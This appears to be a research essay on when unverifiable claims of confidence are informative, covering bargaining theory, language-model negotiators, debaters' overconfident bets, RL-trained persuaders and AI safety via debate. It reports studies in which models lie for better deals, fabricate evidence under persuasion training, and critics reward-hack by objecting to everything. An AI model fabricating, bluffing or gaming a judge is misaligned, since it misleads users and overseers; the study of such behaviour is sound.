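Each buyer does best by telling the truth. Sounding indifferent lowers the price by 20 but halves the chance of a deal, and only a buyer that values the item at more than 90 is worse off for it. Neither side gains by writing a different price afterwards, because a lower bid or a higher ask would lose the deal.

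The settlement example lacks this trade-off. A weak claimant that admitted its weakness would get 40. If it claimed strength, it would get 70 if the supplier settled and 30 if the case went to trial. It would therefore be honest only if at least three quarters of such claims led to a trial. But a supplier that believes the claim would rather pay 70 than lose 80, so it has no reason to go to trial. In the sale, the seller has a reason to turn down the indifferent buyer, because another customer may offer more.

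Whether such claims are informative also depends on how the parties set the price. If the seller could name a final price after listening, she would charge a self-declared keen buyer 100, so no buyer would admit to being keen. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove a more general result for a seller who posts a price for one good. However many rounds of talk come first, neither side gets more on average than in an equilibrium where the talk conveys nothing.

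That holds even where honest talk would benefit both sides. In one of their examples, the buyer's value is 100, 50 or 10, and the seller's cost is 40 or 0. Without talk, the seller charges 50. The buyer proposes to say "B" if his value is 50 and "A" otherwise. If he kept to this, her average profit would rise from 11.90 to 15.60 and his average gain from 2.50 to 2.70. But a buyer with a value of 50 gains nothing by saying "B", while saying "A" would give him a 60% chance of buying at 10, an average gain of 24. The seller expects this and ignores what he says.

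Unbacked claims about how much an agent wants a deal can be informative if claims that win better terms also risk losing the deal, the listener has its own reason to let the deal go, and a speaker that admits it is keen still keeps some of the gain. If any of these conditions fails, the speaker has to give something up to make its claim informative.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser also find that talk can help when there is more to discuss than a single price, for instance when the parties trade several goods. In their car showroom example, a buyer states his favourite colour before he learns the colour of the dealer's only car. Half of buyers would buy only their favourite colour, and would pay 40 for it. The rest would pay 48 for their favourite and 46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges 46. With talk, she charges 40 if the car matches the stated colour and 46 if it doesn't, which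 raises her average profit from 8 to 9 and the buyer's average gain from 0.5 to 2. However, the second kind of buyer would gain as much by naming the wrong colour, so the result depends on him telling the truth when he has no incentive either way.

### Evidence from an online market

Sellers in a real market seem to face the trade-off that Farrell and Gibbons describe. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) analysed millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items did, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. According to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, earlier work had attributed the lower offers to behavioural biases and advised sellers to avoid round numbers. Backus and colleagues instead interpret a round number as a cheap-talk signal that the seller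 is ready to deal.

The figures allow a rough calculation of which sellers should use a round price. Suppose an item sells 50% of the time at a precise listing, for $100, and 60% of the time at a round one, for $90. A seller who values the unsold item at $20 gains $42 on average from the round listing and $40 from the precise one. If she values it at $60, she gains $18 from the round listing and $20 from the precise one. The choice of price can therefore separate eager sellers from patient ones at no direct cost. However, the round price is an admission of weakness, and a patient seller can claim strength with a precise price only because eager sellers do better with a round one.

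People may also be more honest than any of these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment by Valley and colleagues as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying. Bargainers in the experiment who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than is theoretically possible for self-interested parties with private information.

### Learned negotiators

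Early experiments with artificial negotiators gave a result close to Fearon's. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents to divide items that each agent privately valued differently. The agents could exchange formal proposals and send symbols that had no initial meaning and no direct effect on their payoffs. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate through the proposals but made no effective use of the symbols. Agents rewarded for their joint result did learn to use them. The experiment tested whether the symbols helped agents reach better deals. It could not show whether agents lied about their strength, because the symbols had no agreed meaning.

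In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues later found that self-interested agents can learn to communicate if their interests overlap more than they conflict. This fits the theory better than the earlier all-or-nothing result. They used a simple sender-receiver game rather than a negotiation, and they too judged communication by how well the agents did, not by whether their claims were true.

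### Language models as negotiators

Language models already share a language, so their claims can be true or false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to the question of stated confidence, because it studies both honesty and credulity in language models that bargain with private information. In one negotiation, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 offers the item at $1.95, 51% more, and calls this a "fair price". The buyer doesn't know the seller's reservation price. The phrase is misleading but hard to call false, and it includes no probability to compare with an outcome.

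*PieArena* (2026) found that agents that lied more than their counterparties tended to get a larger share of the gains, and that agents with better reputation scores tended to get a smaller share. An agent that told one more lie per message than its counterparty got a share 3.2 percentage points larger on average. For typical differences between the two agents, lying more was associated with a share 1.9 points larger, and a better reputation with a share 1.8 points smaller. The analysis covers 3,270 runs that ended in a valid, mutually beneficial deal over several issues, and adjusts for differences between scenarios and models.

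These are correlations, and they leave out every negotiation that failed. If a false claim of strength wins better terms but sometimes ends the talks, as in the settlement example, an analysis of completed deals will overstate how much such claims help. The lie rate also counts false statements of any kind, so it doesn't measure how the other side responded to a particular claim about strength.

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with different amounts of information about each other. In one conversation, an agent's false claim about costs hid that it would gain from the trade. The study also tracked "final offers", a common way to claim that one can do without a deal. When two copies of the same model bargained with full information, 17 of 30 negotiations contained a final offer, and 13 of those 17 also involved an increased demand.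 With coarser information, only 5 of 30 contained a final offer, 2 of them with an increased demand. A final offer is informative only if making it puts the deal at risk, and these counts don't show whether it did or how the other side responded.

Other bargaining experiments provide less evidence about claims of strength. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller with hidden reservation prices exchange messages and formal price offers. An agent that accepts a price beyond its reservation price gets a negative payoff. Payoffs depend only on the deal, so an agent could score well with honest messages, bluffs or messages that the other side ignores.

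A coordination game shows the listener's response more clearly. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four language models played five rounds, and in each round they announced a choice before making one. Each player earned 10 if all four cooperated. Otherwise, players that cooperated earned nothing and those that didn't earned 3. In one condition, a scripted player always announced cooperation and never cooperated. The other players cooperated in 98% of their choices in the first round, 43% in the second and still 38% in the last, although the scripted player made the payoff of 10 impossible.

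Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually did not, and lost heavily as a result. Some language models may therefore keep acting on a counterparty's words after the evidence has discredited them. But these were statements of intent, which the players could check a moment later, and a claim about one's chances in court is much harder to disprove.

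These experiments measure false statements, deals or responses to broken promises, but none varies how sure a negotiator says it is while holding its evidence and offers fixed. Researchers could do this with the settlement example by giving one agent a 70% or 40% chance of winning, letting it state any number, and recording that number and the other agent's next offer. Replacing the stated number with a random one, while leaving the rest of the message unchanged, would show whether the other agent responds to it. Comparing the original numbers with the true chances would show whether they contain information the other agent should use.

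## Mistaken self-assessment and learned exaggeration

A negotiator that claims a 90% chance of winning in court when its true chance is 70% may be bluffing, or it may believe the figure. It may also say 90% out of habit, even when the exaggeration gains it nothing, because its training rewarded it for sounding sure. The cause matters even to a listener that corrects the number using a record of such claims, because it affects whether the record still applies. A sincere error will show up in a routine test as well as in a negotiation, while a bluffer may give accurate numbers in the test and inflated ones when it has something to gain.

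Researchers can separate these causes by asking a model the same questions with and without something at stake, before and after a stage of training. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time throughout but ends up stating 80% confidence.

| Cause of the inflated 80% | Before training, nothing at stake | Before training, something at stake | After training, nothing at stake | After training, something at stake |
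|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Response to present incentives | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Habit learned in training | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Bluffing learned in training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

A researcher can still measure each cause when several combine. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time might state 65% confidence when it has nothing to gain and 70% when it has something to gain. After training, it might state 75% and 85%. The 85% figure is 25 points too high. Of those points, 5 are the original error, 5 are the original response to the stakes, 10 were added by training in both situations, and 5 were added by training only when the model has something to gain.

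The comparison works only if the researcher also measures accuracy in every condition. In *The Confidence Game*, nearly two thirds of the extra overconfidence came from a fall in accuracy. Training can change a model's private confidence as well as the confidence it states. If a model used to give the same answer in six samples out of ten and now does so in eight, but is still right only 60% of the time, it has become overconfident, even though its stated 80% matches its private confidence. A higher average also doesn't show that the reports became less informative, as speaker C's inflated numbers illustrate.

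### Bets on winning a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and neither side saw the other's speech for a round before finishing its own. After each speech, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100 and explained their reasoning in a scratchpad.

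One debater wins and the other loses, so accurate bets must average 50% over many debates, whoever the judge is. The actual averages were much higher in most conditions and rose as the debates went on. Each row of the table covers 60 debates.

| Condition | Opening bet | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
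| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told that the odds are even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, bets public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both debaters to be more than 75% sure of winning. That is too strong for a single debate, because each debater has just written a speech the other hasn't read, and both may have good reason to think their own is strong. Over many debates, though, the bets can't all be accurate. In 37 of the 60 debates between different models, both sides ended above 75%, and in another 19 only one side did. At most 56 of those 93 bets above 75%, or 60%, could have won.

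The rise in the average bet is also a mistake. An argument that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount, so individual bets should move up and down while the average stays at 50%. One possible reason is that each debater, when it bet, had read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. A debater that doesn't allow for the missing reply will become more confident after every round.

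Prasad and Nguyen tested a prompt that told the models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. Bets between copies still started high, at 67.0%, but rose by only 3 points, to 70.1%, instead of 11. In another test, they told each model that it faced a highly skilled debater, though it actually faced a copy of itself. The opening bets averaged 63.9%, almost the same as before, although a debater that took the warning seriously should probably have bet less than 50%.

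### Why bluffing is a poor explanation

Most of these bets were private, so they could not have been bluffs. If the models had been holding back in private, or exaggerating only to impress an opponent, their public bets should have been higher than their private ones. In debates between copies, public opening bets averaged 63.5% and private ones 64.1%, a difference well within chance. Bets also rose by almost the same amount over the debate, 10.7 points in public and 11.1 in private.

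However, the paper is inconsistent about the wording of the public condition. According to its tables, the models were not told that their chance was exactly 50%, but the prompt printed in its appendix tells them this. If the appendix is right, the public condition should be compared with the private bets of models that knew the odds, and publicity raised the opening average by 13.5 points, which would look a lot like bluffing.

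The results for individual models fit the tables much better. On average, a model's public opening bet differed by 3.6 points from its ordinary private bet and by 13.8 points from the private bet it made when it knew the odds. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, opened at exactly 50% every time it knew the odds, but averaged 70% in ordinary private debates and 72% in public ones. Bluffing would not naturally keep each model's public bets so close to its ordinary private bets.

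Prasad and Nguyen also had another model compare the private reasoning with the bets. When the reasoning included a number, the bet differed from it 20.4% of the time for public bets and 17.6% for private ones. At most half of the reasoning included a number, so this difference comes to about five bets or fewer. Some bluffing did occur, since the paper includes examples of reasoning that describes a deliberately strategic bet. But bluffing cannot explain why average bets were as high in private as in public.

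The experiment is a weaker test of what models do when bluffing would benefit them, because an opponent that saw a high bet could not give up the debate or offer better terms. The payoffs were also badly suited to eliciting honest numbers. Under the instructions for the model that compared bets with reasoning, a winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, while a loser forfeits its bet. If the winner gains both amounts, any debater that is more than 50% sure of winning should bet 100. If it gets its own stake back along with its opponent's, a higher bet can only increase its losses, so it should bet nothing. Neither version is a proper scoring rule. The models mostly bet between these extremes, which suggests that they treated the bet as an estimate and largely ignored the payoffs.

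Telling the models the odds lowered their average opening confidence to exactly 50%, though they may only have copied the number from the prompt. The average still rose to 57.1% by the end. About half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which opened below 50% but ended above it. Only o3-mini and QwQ-32B finished where they had started, at about 50%.

People make the same mistake. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters gave themselves an average 65% chance of winning. The human estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets in debates between different models.

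The debates took place between February and May 2025, so the models behind these averages are several generations old by late 2026. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between the ten models' overconfidence and their size, benchmark scores or training in step-by-step reasoning. They contrast this with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately on factual questions. Ten models are too few to show that better models will also be overconfident in debates, but a model's calibration on factual questions is not enough to predict how it will judge its chances in a debate.

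### Confidence in winning and confidence in the answer

A debater can expect to win with an answer that it thinks is wrong. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 75% of the time, however well each side argues. A debater that is p sure of its answer should then put its chance of winning at

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

A debater that believes the judge picks the correct answer 75% of the time should be 70% sure of winning if it is 90% sure of its answer, and never more than 75% sure of winning. But if it believes it can talk the judge into anything, it may be 80% sure of winning with an answer it thinks has a 20% chance of being right. A listener that hears only "I am 80% sure I will win" doesn't know how easily the debater thinks the judge can be misled, so it learns little about whether the answer is right.

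Prasad and Nguyen assigned each model a side in debates on motions with no agreed answer, such as whether professors should engage in public advocacy. The bets therefore measure how well models judge their own performance, and an agent that does this very badly might still know quite well whether its facts are right.

The experiment does not show whether the bets were informative either. Two debaters that bet 90% and 76% are together far too confident, but if the higher bettor usually wins, a listener can still predict the winner by comparing the bets. Testing this requires reliable verdicts, which Prasad and Nguyen did not have. In the 60 debates between different models, their jury of six AI judges was unanimous in only 23, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the 60. The researchers therefore used the average bets to measure calibration, which does not require a verdict.

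### What preference training adds

If a high private bet is not a bluff, the model may be misjudging its chances, or it may have learned to give high numbers whatever it is asked. Prasad and Nguyen can't separate these explanations because they did not run their debates with the same model before and after training. They point out that the average opening bet, about 73%, is close to the 70% that people tend to mean by "probably" or "likely". The opening bet may therefore partly reflect a habit of giving numbers near 70%, with little assessment of the debate itself.

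Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a likely source of such habits. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that the token probabilities of models without this training matched their accuracy fairly well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and later work by West and Potts found worse calibration and more frequent ratings of 7 out of 10 after preference training. Leng and colleagues found that preference training pushed models to express high certainty even when they were wrong.

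The habit can form without any intention to mislead. Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in how sure they sound. They can check the facts on easy questions, so they mark down confident mistakes there. If they can't check the facts on hard questions and prefer the confident version 60% of the time, training makes confident answers to those questions more common. The model already sounded sure on easy questions, where it was usually right, so its confidence becomes less useful for telling the two sets of answers apart. A speaker like A gradually turns into one like D. The exaggeration persists when people later use the model, even though no raters are there to reward it.

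These findings come from GPT-4 and other models of that period, and developers have changed their training since. They also don't show that every kind of preference training has this effect. LACIE trained models on preferences too, but it gave the lowest rank to wrong answers that were accepted, and the models' wording became more informative. How a model learns to express confidence therefore depends on whether the reward distinguishes justified from unjustified certainty.

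### Training a speaker to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed set of evidence. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three rounds, and after each argument another language model, acting as the juror, stated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the overall rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The standard prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

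In the harder version, the juror started at a probability of 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised it by an average of 49 percentage points, to 59%. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, to 96%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the increase grew from 37 points to the same 86. An average of 96% leaves the juror little room to distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

Over the same training, fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six. Both models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to persuade. By the end of training, 73% of cases contained at least one fabrication when the juror started at 50%, and nearly 100% did when it started at 10%.

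Wei and colleagues sorted the models' arguments into 42 strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned, and checked which were associated with higher final beliefs in the juror, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Fabrication, misrepresentation of real evidence and pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the most successful, but so were some legitimate strategies, such as appeals to logic. The reward therefore did not require dishonesty, but it gave the prosecutor no reason to prefer an honest argument to an equally effective dishonest one.

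None of the 42 strategies concerns how certain the speaker sounds, so the results don't show whether training raised stated confidence. The closest strategy is what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, in which the prosecutor tells the juror what probability or verdict to adopt, for instance by urging it to update its belief. Belief coercion became much more common with training, but a prosecutor can tell a juror "you should be 95% sure" without claiming to be 95% sure itself. A reward that rises with the listener's belief would presumably favour confident wording wherever the listener responds to it, but this has not been measured in this setting.

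The juror was also a language model, so its shifts do not show how far people would move. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested trained persuaders on 835 people who read texts about political questions. Training a model on persuasive arguments raised its effect on readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which was not significant.

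### Whether the trained speaker believes its claims

Wei and colleagues ran a version of the comparison between stakes and training on the fabricated claims. One such claim, about an 1804 murder case involving rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing. They collected these claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked each of the three versions whether the claims were true. They either gave the model the case and the evidence outside the conversation, or put it back in its role as prosecutor just before it made the claim and had the judge interrupt with a question it had to answer truthfully.

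Each version recognised fabrications from later in training more easily than earlier ones, but later versions were worse than earlier versions at recognising the same fabrication. All versions accepted more fabrications as true when they were in role than when the researchers asked them directly.

The results suggest that the fabrications have more than one cause. When a model makes a claim in court that it rejects outside the conversation, it is failing to use knowledge it has. When it accepts the claim outside the conversation too, the fabrication looks more like a sincere error, and training made such errors more likely. Wei and colleagues attribute the higher error rate in role to hallucination under pressure, but a prosecutor trying to win a conviction also has a motive to keep defending a claim it knows to be false. The model's answers outside the conversation are the better guide to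 what it believes.

Wei and colleagues added a second training objective that taught models to recognise false claims. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, which suggests that fabrication is not mainly a sincere error. Penalising those strategies made them less common without much improving the models' ability to recognise a fabrication. Knowing that a claim is false and declining to make it are evidently separate skills. Similarly, an agent can know its chance of success and still misreport it.

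### Reducing misconduct and its cost

The most effective remedy combined a prompt listing permitted and forbidden strategies, initial training on 614 honest demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini, and a reward penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that an auditing model found.

On their own, the first two measures reduced misaligned strategies at the start, but the models soon returned to them when the only reward was the juror's belief. In some cases a model used strategies that its own reasoning had identified as forbidden by the prompt. With all three measures, misaligned strategies per case fell by 72.1% for Qwen3-4B and 60.5% for Qwen3-8B after 200 steps. According to Wei and colleagues, this gave both small models a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

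The penalty also made the models much less persuasive. Their effect on the juror grew by 31% and 48.5% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% when they could use any strategy without a penalty.

The size of the penalty helps explain why some misaligned strategies remained. A misaligned strategy is still worth using if it raises the juror's probability by more than 30 points. The penalty is also the same however often a strategy appears, so a prosecutor that has fabricated one piece of evidence incurs no further penalty for fabricating five more. This may be one reason why distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to reduce than coercion. Penalizing each false claim would remove that loophole, as long as the auditor could find them all.

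### Language models against paid human persuaders

People with money at stake are a useful benchmark for how models use certainty. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The quiz taker usually chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers assigned the persuader the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

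| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who chose the assigned answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| The same, when the assigned answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

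Since the persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time, its choice of answer did not indicate which answer was correct. If right and wrong answers are argued for equally often, quiz takers were right 68.8% of the time with Claude and 70.2% of the time with human persuaders. Those who worked alone were right slightly more often than those with Claude. Claude's greater persuasiveness helped quiz takers on some questions and hurt them at least as much on others.

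Claude also sounded more certain than the human persuaders. It used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and more maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", but fewer boosters, which are milder words of emphasis such as "deeply". In an exploratory analysis, only the maximizers helped to explain its advantage, accounting for about 1.5 of its roughly 8 points, while using fewer hedges made no measurable difference.

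That is modest evidence that certainty persuades. Liu and colleagues counted words without regard to context, and maximizers may simply occur alongside other features of Claude's writing. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the people in the first experiment. The analysis also compares models with people, so it doesn't show whether Claude sounded less sure when it argued for a wrong answer, a difference listeners would need to learn anything from its tone.

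The experiment also does not show why Claude expressed certainty. The instructions gave it a side to defend, so its wording could be a response to the task, a general habit from training or, where it had the right answer, a sincere judgement. Asking it the same questions without assigning a side, and counting the same words, would help separate these explanations.

In a quiz study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. Their compliance when it argued for the wrong answer fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the last. Their compliance did not fall significantly when it argued for the right answer. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, while compliance with human persuaders stayed flat. The study measured choices rather than trust, but a general loss of trust should have reduced compliance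 with right answers too. Some quiz takers may instead have learned to recognise weak arguments. They may also have tired of the models' style, since a language model rated both models' messages as far more repetitive than people's.

Some evidence also suggests that quiz takers judged Claude by its errors. Among those who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A listener can therefore use questions they already know the answer to as a short track record for a stranger, provided that the stranger doesn't know which questions those are.

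## Debaters' confidence before a judge

A quiz taker who knows some of the answers can catch a persuader's mistakes, but people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves may not know any. To address this problem, *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and that a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decide which answer is right. Training rewards the debater that wins. The proposal depends on lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie. Unlike the cooperating agents in multi-agent debate, these debaters have directly opposed aims.

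The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The coding AI cites a software library's documentation in response, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version, without reading the rest of the code.

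### Why certainty should count for nothing

Suppose instead that the debaters only state how sure they are. One argues that a database update caused the payment system's failure, and the other blames a network fault. Both have read the logs and know the cause, while the judge starts at 50% for each answer. Each debater's reward is the probability the judge gives to its answer, so the two rewards add up to 1. If one debater states its answer with more certainty than the other, the judge gives that answer 75%. A debater's reward is then as follows.

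| | Opponent says "60%" | Opponent says "90%" |
|---|---|---|
| Debater says "60%" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Debater says "90%" | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A debater gains 0.25 by saying "90%", whatever its opponent says and whether its own answer is right or wrong. Both debaters therefore say "90%", and the judge is back at 50%.

The judge can't solve this by interpreting the numbers differently. The debaters' rewards depend only on what the judge believes, so they face the same contest whatever the true cause is. When one side's gain is the other's loss, each side's average share is the same in every equilibrium of that contest. The debater that blames the update therefore earns the same average share whether or not the update is to blame. But if the messages contained any information and the judge read them correctly, that debater would earn more when the update is to blame, so the messages must be uninformative.

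This proof assumes that both debaters have the same evidence. If they have different evidence, their messages together can be informative in special cases. Otherwise, the result is the same as for a single speaker that always wants to be believed as much as possible, and adding an opponent with the opposite aim doesn't make cheap talk credible.

The argument also assumes that the debaters' rewards add up to a constant, that debaters can express certainty without penalty, that the judge cannot check whether they are really certain, and that expressing certainty helps a false answer as much as a true one. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real debate.

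### Debaters that choose a side or concede

A debater's choice of side might be informative even if its certainty is not. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that AIs free to choose their side will answer honestly because it is easier to win with a true position. They also point out that training AIs to win debates, by definition, rewards persuading the judge rather than being honest.

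Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, identified four models' opinions on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, by asking each question repeatedly and in different words. They then described a judge with the opposite opinion and asked each model which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge. A debater's choice of side may therefore reflect what it expects the judge to think more than what it believes.

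A debater can also reveal what it thinks by conceding. Suppose a critic wins 80% of the time when it attacks a wrong answer and 20% of the time when it attacks a right one. If it thinks an answer is wrong with probability p, it expects to win with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. If a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and conceding earns 0.5, the critic should concede when p is below 50%, so the judge can infer from a concession that the critic thinks the answer is probably right. The two debaters' rewards then no longer add up to a constant, because the debater whose answer stands still earns 1 when the critic concedes. The critic always attacks if conceding earns nothing, or if it can mislead the judge so well that even its false objections win 60% of the time.

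In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic to examine solutions to mathematics problems. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward the more often the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. By then it objected to nearly every solution, so the judge could learn almost nothing from the fact that it objected, although the content of the objection might still be informative. Preliminary debates that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic.

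When the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it could have told the judge more. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. Removing the reward for winning is therefore not always enough to make a debater convey what it knows to the judge.

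### Claims that somebody can check

If a judge can check the disputed fact in three debates out of ten and tosses a coin in the rest, the debater with the right answer wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. The rewards still add up to 1, but they now depend on the truth as well as on what the debaters say. A debate between opponents can therefore be informative, as long as the judge can check some of the claims.

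Experiments often give the judge something to check the debaters' claims against. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters have read and the judge has not. The debaters can use certified quotations, which the judge knows are genuine.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal identify two conditions under which debate helps. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than as testimony to summarise. A judge that accepts that position without verifying it is relying on cheap talk.

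In some disputes, the judge has no single point to check. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is an error somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater can only say it is sure something is wrong, and the judge has no reason to believe this claim.

Their solution, prover-estimator debate, lets an opponent challenge the stated probabilities:

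1. The prover breaks its answer down into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states a probability for each claim.
3. The prover picks a claim and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two continue with that claim in the same way until they reach a question that a person can judge.

A challenge of this kind discourages the estimator from giving probabilities that are too high or too low. Suppose it gives 90% to claims that are right 60% of the time. An opponent that could sell it bets paying $1 if a claim is right, at 90 cents each, would gain 30 cents per bet on average. If the estimator said 30%, the opponent could gain just as much by buying the bets at 30 cents. The estimator can give low probabilities to many of the prover's claims without finding the hidden error, and a prover that doesn't know where the error is can't reliably show which of these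 probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. An honest prover can win if it finds a stable argument, meaning one that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't overturn. For example, if an answer requires ten independent claims to all hold, it is 60% likely when each claim is 95% likely but only 35% likely when each is 90% likely, so the argument is unstable. If any six of the claims are enough, the answer is more than 99% likely in both cases. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are right, because it can't distinguish them from wrong ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.

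### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Certainty could still be informative if debaters found it hard to sound sure of something they don't believe. All four models in the debates on moral questions were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the same side of a question in 84.5% of its rulings on average, whoever was arguing. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often when defending them, even if they argued both sides equally well. When another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the arguments against a debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. Moral questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the correct side tends to win.

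Mathematics provides better evidence. Kenton and colleagues told the model that wrote the solutions to give wrong answers, and rewarded it when the judge accepted them. During training, the model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, which the researchers suggest was the easier way to win. However, when they used a weaker judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors despite training. Being truthful therefore helped the model that wrote the solutions, but did not reliably help the critic.

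Neither experiment measured how sure the debaters sounded. A model may argue better for what it believes while sounding equally certain of every position it argues.

### Confident falsehood and persuasive style

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, easily got models to state falsehoods confidently. They used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each model played every role in its debates. In one role, it neutrally explained the right answer to a question about a common misconception or a similar trap. In another, it forcefully defended a wrong answer, with instructions not to express any doubt. As judge, it read both answers once, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

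Agarwal and Khanna divided this rating by 5 and multiplied it by a confidence score based on token probabilities. They then calculated the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts. For example, a judge that gets three of ten verdicts wrong, with a confidence of 0.8 in each wrong verdict and 0.5 in each right one, scores 2.4/5.9, or 41%. If it were less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones, it would score below 30%.

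The paper reports results by subject, model and answer length rather than as one overall rate. Most models judged best when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Judges usually rated their confidence lower when they were wrong, but Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, remained fairly confident in its mistakes.

The experiment shows that forceful false answers can win, but not that their certainty is the reason. The false answers were also more emotional, and no debate set a forceful correct answer against a neutral false one. Because the neutral answer was always correct, a judge that knew the design could have used tone to pick the right answer every time, just as a listener with a record of A's reversed labels can use them. The model judges had no such record, so the tone could only mislead them.

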